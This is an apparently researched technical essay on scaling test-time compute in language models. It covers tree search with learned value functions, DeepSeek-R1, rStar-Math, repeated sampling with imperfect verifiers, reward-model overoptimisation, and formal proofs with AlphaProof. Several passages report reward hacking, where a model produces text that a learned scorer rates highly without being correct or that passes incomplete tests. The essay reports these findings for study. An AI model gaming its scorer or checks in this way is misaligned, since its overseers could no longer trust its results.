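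Value functions improve with more training data. Xiang and colleagues trained one on 500, 3,000 and then 7,086 questions, and its errors shrank each time. Search guided by it also found more correct answers with fewer tokens. But even the best version remained far behind a perfect value function, and they cite another study in which search was orders of magnitude more efficient with a perfect value function than with a learned one. The weak part is therefore the learned value function, since tree search works on text when its guide is reliable.

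### How inaccurate the learned values are

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, made the most direct measurement of how accurate a value network's estimates are. They studied PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a value network alongside the language model, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and competition problems from MATH. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and counted the correct answers. They then compared the network's estimates with these counts.

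An estimate counted as correct if it was within 5 percentage points of the true value. The network's accuracy started low and climbed to 65% by the end of training. In a second test, the network rated five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, it rated the best step highest little more often than the one time in five expected by chance. A search has to make this kind of comparison at every branch.

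The same networks looked well trained by the usual measure, since their predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes. They had probably learned to tell easy questions from hard ones, which accounts for most of that variation but doesn't help in choosing between two steps on the same question. Comparing steps is also hard because, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, most steps hardly change the chance of success.

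They then replaced the network with nine new completions from each point. These estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time and usually identified the best of five steps. Nine completions can only give a multiple of one ninth, so such high accuracy suggests that most partial solutions were almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Training with these estimates reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, even though each training step took longer. Good value estimates for reasoning are therefore possible and useful, but getting them requires running the model many times.

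In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested how well such scorers guide search. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with the process reward model published with it, on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight full solutions, keep the one with the highest final score | 72.7% |
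| Beam search (keep the four best partial solutions at each step) | 71.9% |
| Greedy search (keep the best of 6 next steps) | 71.6% |
| Greedy search (keep the best of 20 next steps) | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search (always extend the highest-scoring partial solution) | 46.0% |

The tree searches used considerably more tokens than writing eight full solutions, but none did better. At least one of the eight solutions was right in 79.8% of cases, but the scorer often failed to select it. Considering 20 possible next steps instead of 6 brought no improvement. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling next steps until a higher score no longer seems worth the extra computation, and it did significantly worse than the eight full solutions. Snell and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2024 on easy questions, where beam search began to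 favor steps that the scorer mistakenly rated highly.

Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the tree methods, and the version in this experiment did not use a value function for intermediate steps. It completed each solution and applied the scorer only at the end.

Cinquin and colleagues add that the scorer gets less reliable further from the end. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would correlate less with the final outcome early in a solution, when that outcome is still open. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who compared estimates with true chances, found the opposite pattern, with errors that grew as the solution went on. They suspect that the network had memorised typical openings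 and handled the more varied text that followed poorly. Both studies used small models with one kind of scorer each, so a scorer built from a frontier model might do better.

### What DeepSeek tried and gave up

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, has a short section on failed attempts to use process rewards and Monte Carlo tree search. Many people cite this section as proof that AlphaZero's method doesn't work for language.

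DeepSeek's developers give three reasons for dropping process rewards. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. The third reason is that a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, in which the model finds text that scores well without being right. The scorer then has to be retrained repeatedly, which takes more computation and complicates the rest of training. DeepSeek instead used simple rules that checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran a program against test cases.

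DeepSeek's attempt at tree search followed AlphaZero closely. The researchers prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided a search through them. They trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process. Because text branches so much more than chess, they capped the number of extensions at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also could not reproduce the round-by-round improvement in the value model that had made AlphaGo stronger.

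The section gives no figures, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how close the attempts came or how much effort went into them. The researchers warn that their failures don't show the methods to be unworkable. They also say that process rewards are good at ranking finished answers, and that tree search can improve a model's answers if it has a ready-made value model. They failed to get the cycle working in which search trains the model and the model improves the search. That is strong evidence that AlphaZero's method can't be quickly copied to language models, but weak evidence about search used while a model is answering, which is what Brown's argument is about.

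R1's simpler method spread quickly, and much of the 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models followed its example. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) quotes a researcher who said R1 had been "quite influential". Research on tree search also grew rapidly, according to a survey by Wei and colleagues, so tree search's poor record is probably not due to a lack of attempts.

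### Where tree search has worked

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek published its paper, researchers at Microsoft reported success with the cycle DeepSeek had abandoned. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 747,000 mathematics problems. A tree search generated millions of solutions, which the researchers used to train both the model and its scorer. They then used the improved model and scorer in the next search, for four rounds in all.

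They addressed each of DeepSeek's difficulties. The model wrote every step twice, once in words and once as Python code, so the code gave the step a definite form. Running the code checked the step, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, explains. The scorer, which they call a process preference model, learned to tell better steps from worse ones instead of predicting an exact value. This suits labels that are too noisy to give exact values but good enough to separate the best steps from the worst.

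*rStar-Math* (2025), a January preprint, reports that training and search raised a Qwen model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 58.8% to 90.0%, 4.5 points above o1-preview. Phi3-mini, a model about half the size, went from 41.4% to 86.4%. On AIME, the Qwen version solved an average of 8 of 15 problems (53.3%), which is better than a single sample from o1-preview but well short of the full o1.

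These numbers combine the effects of four rounds of training and search at test time, so they don't show how much search alone added. An earlier experiment by Feng and colleagues, which Xiang and colleagues describe, separates the two. It repeated AlphaZero's cycle of search and training on a small scale, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on school-level word problems. Before training on the search results, the model scored 41.4% without search and 51.9% with it. After training, it scored 47.9% and 56.5%. Search therefore added 10.5 points before training and 8.6 points after.

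In a 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues find that tree search commonly gains 10–40% in mathematics and programming, where the final result can be checked reliably, but only marginally in open-ended writing. When the scorer is only loosely related to correctness, accuracy can fall as the search gets longer, as in the example with step A. They name the quality of the scorer and the amount of computing required as the field's two main bottlenecks. One reason to discount the 10–40% is that tree search is compared with a single answer built from the most likely tokens, which is a weak baseline. When Cinquin and colleagues gave the rival method eight solutions and a scorer too, tree search's advantage disappeared.

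The successes and failures are fairly consistent with each other. Tree search helps when code, known answers or a game engine provide the values, but it helps little when a learned scorer has to judge unfinished prose.

### Search inside one chain of thought

Defenders of Brown's argument can accept all of this, but they reply that a reasoning model doesn't need a separate program to manage a tree, because reinforcement learning teaches it to explore, check its work and backtrack as it writes. Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, call chain of thought a "soft" search, better suited to reasoning because the possible solutions have less structure than a game tree.

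A good practical reason to prefer searching within a chain of thought is that abandoned attempts stay in the text, so the model can use what went wrong in one attempt when it writes the next. In an outer tree search, the model usually writes each branch without the others in its context, so it can make the same mistake in all of them.

*Stream of Search* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn search as text. It used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 51 from 2, 5, 8 and 50. A small model with 250 million parameters learned to continue written records of ordinary search programs solving these puzzles, including the dead ends and backtracking. Reinforcement learning then made the model more accurate, with fewer arithmetic errors and shorter searches.

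Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different budgets and found that success rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as in OpenAI's chart for o1. But they note that the trained model's overall success rate was only comparable to that of the search programs it had learned from. Reinforcement learning made the search more efficient but did not produce a better search algorithm.

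Mistakes in the training text are useful. Xiang and colleagues describe another study, in which a model with 124 million parameters learned from solutions that included wrong steps followed by corrections. With a 50% rate of wrong steps, accuracy on hard problems was 94%, compared with 78% after training on flawless solutions. Simonds and Lau recorded mathematicians thinking aloud, turned the recordings into 100 long worked solutions with false starts and checks, and trained GPT-4o mini on them. Its AIME accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.9%, while training on the standard published solutions, which go straight to the answer, resulted in 4–6%.

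Xiang and colleagues call this longer record of exploration a "Meta Chain-of-Thought". They argue that a textbook proof leaves out most of the work that led to it, so a model that learns from textbooks learns how to write finished proofs but not how to find them. In published chains of thought from o1, they saw the model jump between ideas, return to earlier points and repeat itself, much like a tree search written out in order. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking instead carried one attempt through to the end and then started over.

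They guessed that OpenAI had put written-out searches into o1's training. DeepSeek's results suggest that this isn't necessary. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the right format, yet during training the model began to re-examine its steps, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because R1-Zero's base model might have been trained on o1's text from the internet, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of Qwen2-Math-7B.

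### Is it the same kind of search?

A language model that thinks longer is searching in the broad sense, because it examines possible continuations before it commits to an answer. Poker and Go needed different search algorithms, so the poor record of tree search in language is no reason to reject the claim that more test-time compute will help.

The sizes of the gains in games are a poor guide to language models, because they were all measured with explicit search. AlphaZero's rule keeps an exact count of what the program has tried, and its exploration bonus guarantees that the search will eventually return to any move it has neglected. Nothing guarantees this in a chain of thought. A model may repeat the same three ideas for 50,000 tokens, and Xiang and colleagues found a great deal of such repetition even in advanced models. AlphaZero's network also gave an explicit value for every position,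 learned from the exact results of millions of games. A reasoning model like R1-Zero learns to judge its own progress only indirectly, through rewards for final answers. Search in Go was worth 2,130 Elo points to a system with both of these features, so that figure can't be used to forecast the gain for a system with neither.

A closer comparison is the version of Schultz and colleagues' chess model that wrote out its own search tree, but it had learned from Stockfish's scores. In mathematics, Xiang and colleagues reproduce mixed results for an early version of R1. A longer chain of thought used tokens more efficiently than a vote among many separate solutions at moderate budgets, but it did no better than large-scale voting at the largest budgets.

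### Where the training targets come from

Search also gives AlphaZero better play to learn from than its policy's immediate choices, a function that chain of thought only partly replaces. During training, the policy learns to match the share of tries that the search gave each move. Suppose the policy gives one move in a corner fight 45% and a neighbouring move 30%, but the search gives them 20% and 70% of its tries. Training then pushes the policy towards 20% and 70%, and the next search starts from this better policy and can look further.

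Reinforcement learning on chains of thought has no such teacher. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions, and the training software gave solution i the score

A = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16. If four solutions are right (reward 1) and twelve are wrong (reward 0), the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the right solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

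AlphaZero gets a training target for every move, while this method gets one score for a text of perhaps 10,000 tokens. An unhelpful step in a correct solution therefore receives as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The model learns to backtrack because solutions that recover from an error are rewarded, but this way of assigning credit is probably also why its solutions still contain so much repetition.

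The more serious limit is on hard questions. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing about the answer. When the chance of success is one in a thousand, only about 1.6% of such groups will contain a correct solution. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem, because one side wins almost every game of Go and search can improve on the policy at any level of skill. *DeepSearch* (2025) argues that adding more training steps may not be enough. It tries to recover AlphaZero's advantage by using Monte Carlo tree search during training, so that the model explores more widely and learns from the exploration as well as from correct solutions.

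### Does the training add new ability?

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model already produces now and then, it might make the model more reliable without making it more capable. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured coverage, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. The trained models did clearly better with a single sample, but the original models solved more problems when N was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the originals, and that training had narrowed the range of solutions the models try. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did add reasoning that the original models lacked.

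Two replies came within a few months. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued that the training runs behind the finding were too short. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Wen and colleagues (2025) questioned the measure. A model that guesses often enough will get the right number on a mathematics test by luck, even when its reasoning makes no sense. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead of the originals even with many samples.

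Together, the two replies make the strong reading of Yue and colleagues' result doubtful. A weaker reading still stands, that much of what reinforcement learning does is make rare successes common. DeepSeek's experience fits this weaker reading. Its first attempts, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a somewhat larger one, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers became longer and more repetitive. In those experiments, substantial gains appeared only after DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. Size isn't the only thing that matters, though, since Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did improve.

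Raising a model's success rate from one in a thousand to one in two is as good as a new ability for a user, and it saves a great deal of computation. The difference between a higher success rate and a new ability matters more for the third claim, that gains will continue up to very hard open problems. AlphaZero could start from random moves and go far beyond human play because each search gave it better play to imitate. A language model that learns from its own samples needs an occasional success to start from, and it may have none on a problem nobody has solved.

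## How far can repeated sampling go when the checker makes mistakes?

The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to ask it many times and keep one answer. This needs no search tree, value function or further training. But high coverage, meaning that at least one sample is right for most questions, helps the user only if the program also chooses a right answer.

### Why coverage keeps rising

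The coverage curves that later work builds on come from *Large Language Monkeys*, by Bradley Brown (not Noam Brown), Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models such as Meta's Llama 3, in school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Coverage was still rising after thousands of samples, often in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On programming contest problems, the coverage of a small model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

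They also ran an agent up to 250 times on each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs from software projects. The agent solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% and cost $39.

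If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, N independent samples include a right answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the chance that at least one sample is correct is about 10% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000. As samples are added, this chance approaches 100% for any problem where p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is above zero. Because p varies widely across the problems in a test, each tenfold increase in samples makes a correct answer likely on another group of harder problems.

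That spread of difficulty also makes coverage rise slowly. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reused the samples from *Large Language Monkeys* and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. Ten tries give 61% coverage, compared with the 96% they would give if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that under a common model of difficulty the share of unsolved problems falls as N^−α, where N is the number of samples and a smaller α means more problems that the model rarely solves. Halving the share of unsolved problems then takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, or 16 times as many when α = 1/4.

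Right answers reached by faulty reasoning also somewhat inflate coverage on mathematics tests. Wen and colleagues raised this objection against Yue and colleagues. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's mathematics model Minerva, reports 84.5% coverage on MATH with 256 samples from the 62-billion-parameter version. The researchers read the solutions to problems where only one sample had the right answer and the vote had failed. They estimated that about 30% of these solutions used faulty reasoning, and that true coverage was above 68%.

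### Why voting stops helping

Noam Brown uses Minerva in his Stanford slides as an early example of test-time compute in language models. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% when voting picked the most common of 64 answers. That is a large gain for a method that needs no checker. But Brown notes that voting "flatlines before 100 samples", and the Minerva paper reports that 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy that voting reached with many more.

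The same thing happens with many more samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, coverage of MATH problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: a vote, the highest score from a learned scorer, and a vote weighted by those scores. The accuracy of the method that improved most over that range rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. In Iyengar's analysis of the same samples, plain voting was right on about 43% of problems, while coverage was 98%.

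Voting levels off because more samples only give a better estimate of which answer the model produces most often. Once that is clear, further samples can't change the result. Suppose that on the earlier counting question a model gives the correct answer, 401, in 30% of samples, gives 467 in 40%, and spreads the rest over other answers. The vote picks 401 30% of the time with one sample, about 11% of the time with 100, and almost never with 1,000, although coverage passes 97% after ten samples.

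Bay and Yearick call the share of problems whose most common answer is right the "modal ceiling". They measured it using 256 answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, while the accuracy of voting stopped rising at 45% after about 64 samples, still well above the roughly 27% for a single answer. The model got only 20% of the problems right more than half the time, but on many others its wrong answers varied enough that the right answer was still the most common. Voting therefore works well when mistakes are random and badly when the model keeps making the same mistake. It also can't pick out a rare right answer, and right answers to open problems are likely to be rare.

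### A formula for an imperfect verifier

A verifier can find rare answers because it judges each one separately. Iyengar's formula gives the chance of success when that verifier sometimes makes mistakes. For one model and one problem, let

- p be the chance that a sample is right,
- t be the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer,
- f be the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and
- N be the number of samples.

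A sample is both right and accepted with probability a = tp. The verifier also accepts some wrong answers, so the total probability that it accepts a sample is s = tp + f(1 − p). The program submits one of the accepted answers at random and fails if there are none.

The verifier rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted answer is right with probability a/s. Because the samples are independent, this doesn't depend on how many others the verifier accepted. Multiplying the two gives the chance S of submitting a right answer:

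S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and S approaches a/s. More samples make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If one sample in ten is right, 13.5% of samples are accepted and 9% are both accepted and right, so success can't pass 67%. If one in a thousand is right, about 5.1% are accepted and 0.09% are both accepted and right, so the limit is 1.8%.

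| Samples | Coverage, 1 in 10 right | Success, 1 in 10 right | Coverage, 1 in 1,000 right | Success, 1 in 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 67% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 67% | 63% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 67% | nearly 100% | 1.8% |

On the harder problem, success stops improving after about 100 samples, when the chance that any of them is right is still only one in ten. By 10,000 samples, at least one right answer is almost certain, but the verifier has also accepted about 500 wrong ones.

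Before checking, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 18 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999. For an accepted answer to the harder problem to have an even chance of being right, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one in every thousand wrong answers. On a problem that a model solves once in a million tries, it would have to accept fewer than one in every million. So for repeated sampling to keep helping as problems get harder, the verifier's false positive rate has to fall as fast as the model's rate of right answers.

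Rejecting right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, a equals s and the limit is 100%. A verifier that rejects a tenth of right answers then needs only about a ninth more samples. But if it rejects every right answer to a problem, more samples won't solve that problem. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming problems, the test cases rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct, often because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one.

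### Weaker models and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on real code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests. Their models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B to Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command family and GPT-4o. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as verifiers. They then checked whether accepted programs really worked by running them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks.

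One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number. The program passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests.

Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share of the weaker models' programs were wrong. Several models had a limit below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they couldn't match it through any amount of resampling with those tests. On these tasks, at least, no amount of test-time compute can replace training. But with the extended tests as the verifier, the same weak models would have a much higher limit.

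Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite finding on the same data, because the two papers measure different things. Iyengar's false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and it rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass the tests more often, but it makes far fewer of them. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

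The number of attempts also matters when a mistake does damage. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and a wrong program that passed a penalty, then looked for the limit on attempts that gave the highest average reward, ignoring the computation used. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

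Later attempts are riskier, even though the model doesn't remember earlier ones, because tasks tend to be either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones are usually solved early, which leaves mostly hard ones for later attempts. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple statistical model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. We can use these values to calculate what happens on each attempt if the tests have rejected all the earlier ones.

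| Attempt | Chance that the task is an easy one | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, the tests are more likely to accept a wrong program than a correct one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the user should stop after one, and if it does a little over five times as much, the user should not start.

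The best number of attempts isn't always this small. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives increased more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best number of attempts was much higher when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. HumanEval and MBPP are also old benchmarks whose tests cover unusually few cases, and a software team with a thorough test suite would see fewer false positives.

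### Asking more judges

If one verifier multiplies the odds by 18, three independent verifiers that all had to accept an answer would multiply them by 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832. On the problem with one right sample in a thousand, this would raise the limit from 1.8% to 85%. The calculation depends on the verifiers making their mistakes independently.

Language-model judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar analysed eight models' verdicts on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to 500 MATH problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single judge, picked at random, accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its acceptance less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones. The limit on success from repeated sampling was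 therefore slightly lower with nine calls than with one, and actual success hardly changed.

On GPQA's science questions, extra judges did help. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right ones by 7%. With 64 sampled answers, this added 4.8 percentage points to success. The rule behind both results is simple. Let F₁ and Fₖ be the chances that one judge and a majority of k accept a wrong answer, and let T₁ and Tₖ be the same chances for a right answer. Extra calls lower the limit when

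Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

A majority vote favors whichever verdict most judges already give. If most of them would accept a particular wrong answer, a majority vote over nine calls is more likely to accept it than a single call is.

Models that write answers also tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Mixing the two added only 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five it would have added if their failures were independent. In a later version of SWE-bench, all 175 systems that developers had submitted failed on the same 26 of 500 real software problems.

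In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task to see which judges help most, comparing the limit a/s with the accuracy of a single answer. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a related model's checks, and most from a judge in a different family. Strong models were especially likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. So developers can get some independence, but only by using a different model as the judge.

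### Too much trust in a learned scorer

Best-of-N sampling submits the answer with the highest score instead of choosing at random among the accepted ones. With many samples, its success depends on what share of the highest-scoring answers are right.

A larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer badly overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and they trained smaller scorers on its preferences. They then used a small scorer to pick the best of n answers and the large one to grade that choice. As n grew, the small scorer's ratings of the chosen answers kept rising, while the large scorer's rose at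 first and then fell.

The fitted curve for the true gain is

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gain is highest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. The decline is gradual because d grows slowly with n. For a scorer that works best with 100 samples, the formula implies a loss of about a quarter of the gain at 10,000 samples and all of it at around 5 million. Over-optimisation in best-of-N is therefore more often a reason to stop early than a cause of sudden failure. Scorers that were larger or had more training data did better and lost less.

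In the mathematical model of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the largest achievable gain grows only as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. The paper tested this with scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per question. The curve fitted well, though for the smallest scorer a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The theory also implies that the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to M, so a developer would need about ten times more comparisons to make use of ten times more samples.

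Both studies use a large model in place of people to measure how well an answer matches a preference, not whether it is correct. A scorer for mathematics may behave differently, since a wrong number is wrong however well the solution reads. The AIME score o1 achieved by re-ranking 1,000 samples suggests that gains from learned scorers need not level off at 100 samples.

### Better checkers and models that check themselves

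One could reply that the verifiers in these studies were poor and that developers can build better ones. Combining many weak scorers has worked in some cases. Iyengar tested Weaver, which merges the verdicts of language-model judges with those of learned scorers. The answer with the highest Weaver score was right on 86–93% of the 500 MATH problems, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. But on GPQA the same method reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. A combined scorer can therefore bring the accuracy of repeated sampling much closer to coverage on one subject but lower it on another.

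Another option is to train a model as the checker. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. When it picked from 48 candidate proofs for each of 18 competition problems, it did better than the model it was trained from and about as well as closed commercial models. Eighteen problems are too few to tell whether its false positives are rare enough for it to pick reliably from many more candidates.

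Developers can also choose better answers without a verifier. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) selects answers by how the model's confidence in its own tokens changes over the course of a solution. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on programming problems from 65.7% with one sample to 69.7%. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) finds that additional samples mostly repeat a few lines of reasoning, and has the model revise each solution before the vote. Both methods help, but neither removes the limit on rare answers.

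Planning how to use a given verifier can help a system reach its limit with less computation, but it doesn't raise that limit. Iyengar's planning method estimates the quantities in the formula from a small set of labelled problems, then decides how many answers to draw, from which models, and how often to check them. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight across the tests, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one test. For example, an agent allowed only one attempt at each software problem solved 25.1% with a checker and 32.5% without one, because the checker rejected correct repairs and the agent couldn't try again.

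More importantly for Noam Brown's argument, modern reasoning models don't work by resampling. His slides describe voting and best-of-N as faster than a chain of thought but less compute-efficient, which fits the earlier results for s1.1-32B. Stroebl and colleagues say their definition of inference scaling excludes the methods used to train o1, because they studied only what one can do with a finished model. Their results are evidence that a weak model can't match a strong one through repeated sampling, but they don't show that a model trained to reason will stop improving when it thinks for longer.

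Such training can change both numbers that set the limit, because it makes right answers more common and can make the model better at judging its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to check their own solutions to mathematics problems. Using those checks to choose among samples then beat plain sampling and voting. Models trained only to check solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them, and wrote much shorter solutions.

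This may also explain why Lu and colleagues found little benefit in asking a model to check its solution afterwards. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already corrected the errors it can recognise will find few more by checking again.

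The formula still partly applies within a chain of thought. A model that tries one approach after another and stops at the first result it accepts is also sampling with an imperfect verifier. The exact limit a/s doesn't apply, because the model can learn from a failed attempt, which means its attempts aren't independent, and it can return to an answer it accepted too early. But if it accepts a particular kind of mistake every time, thinking longer won't correct that mistake, just as nine calls to similar judges didn't.

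## What happens when the checker is exact?

Writing formal proofs is closer to playing a board game than any other task people give to language models. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, where a small core program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. The chance that the kernel accepts a wrong proof is practically zero, so repeated attempts can approach a 100% success rate on any problem the model sometimes solves.

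### A proof as a game

To prove in Lean that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a person or program starts with that claim as the goal and enters tactics, which are commands that each apply one kind of reasoning. The induction tactic replaces the goal with two new ones. The first is that 0² + 0 is even, which a calculation tactic proves immediately. The second is that if k² + k is even, then so is (k + 1)² + (k + 1). That last expression equals (k² + k) + 2(k + 1), the sum of two even numbers. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error.

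Like the rules of Go, Lean therefore determines the exact state after each step, rejects illegal steps and recognises when the proof is complete. But many tactics take a formula or an earlier theorem as input, so the number of possible steps is unlimited, unlike in Go. A failed search for a proof also leaves the claim undecided, whereas a game of Go ends with a winner.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

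Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. Google DeepMind published the details in *Nature* in November 2025. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, outlines the search. Each point in the tree is an unfinished proof with its remaining goals, and a version of Monte Carlo tree search chooses which tactics to explore.

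Unlike search in Go, this search has to handle tactics that split a goal in two, as induction does. The program has to prove both parts, so the search passes the value of the harder one back up the tree. If one part has a 90% chance of success and the other 10%, an average of 50% would make a nearly hopeless proof attempt look promising.

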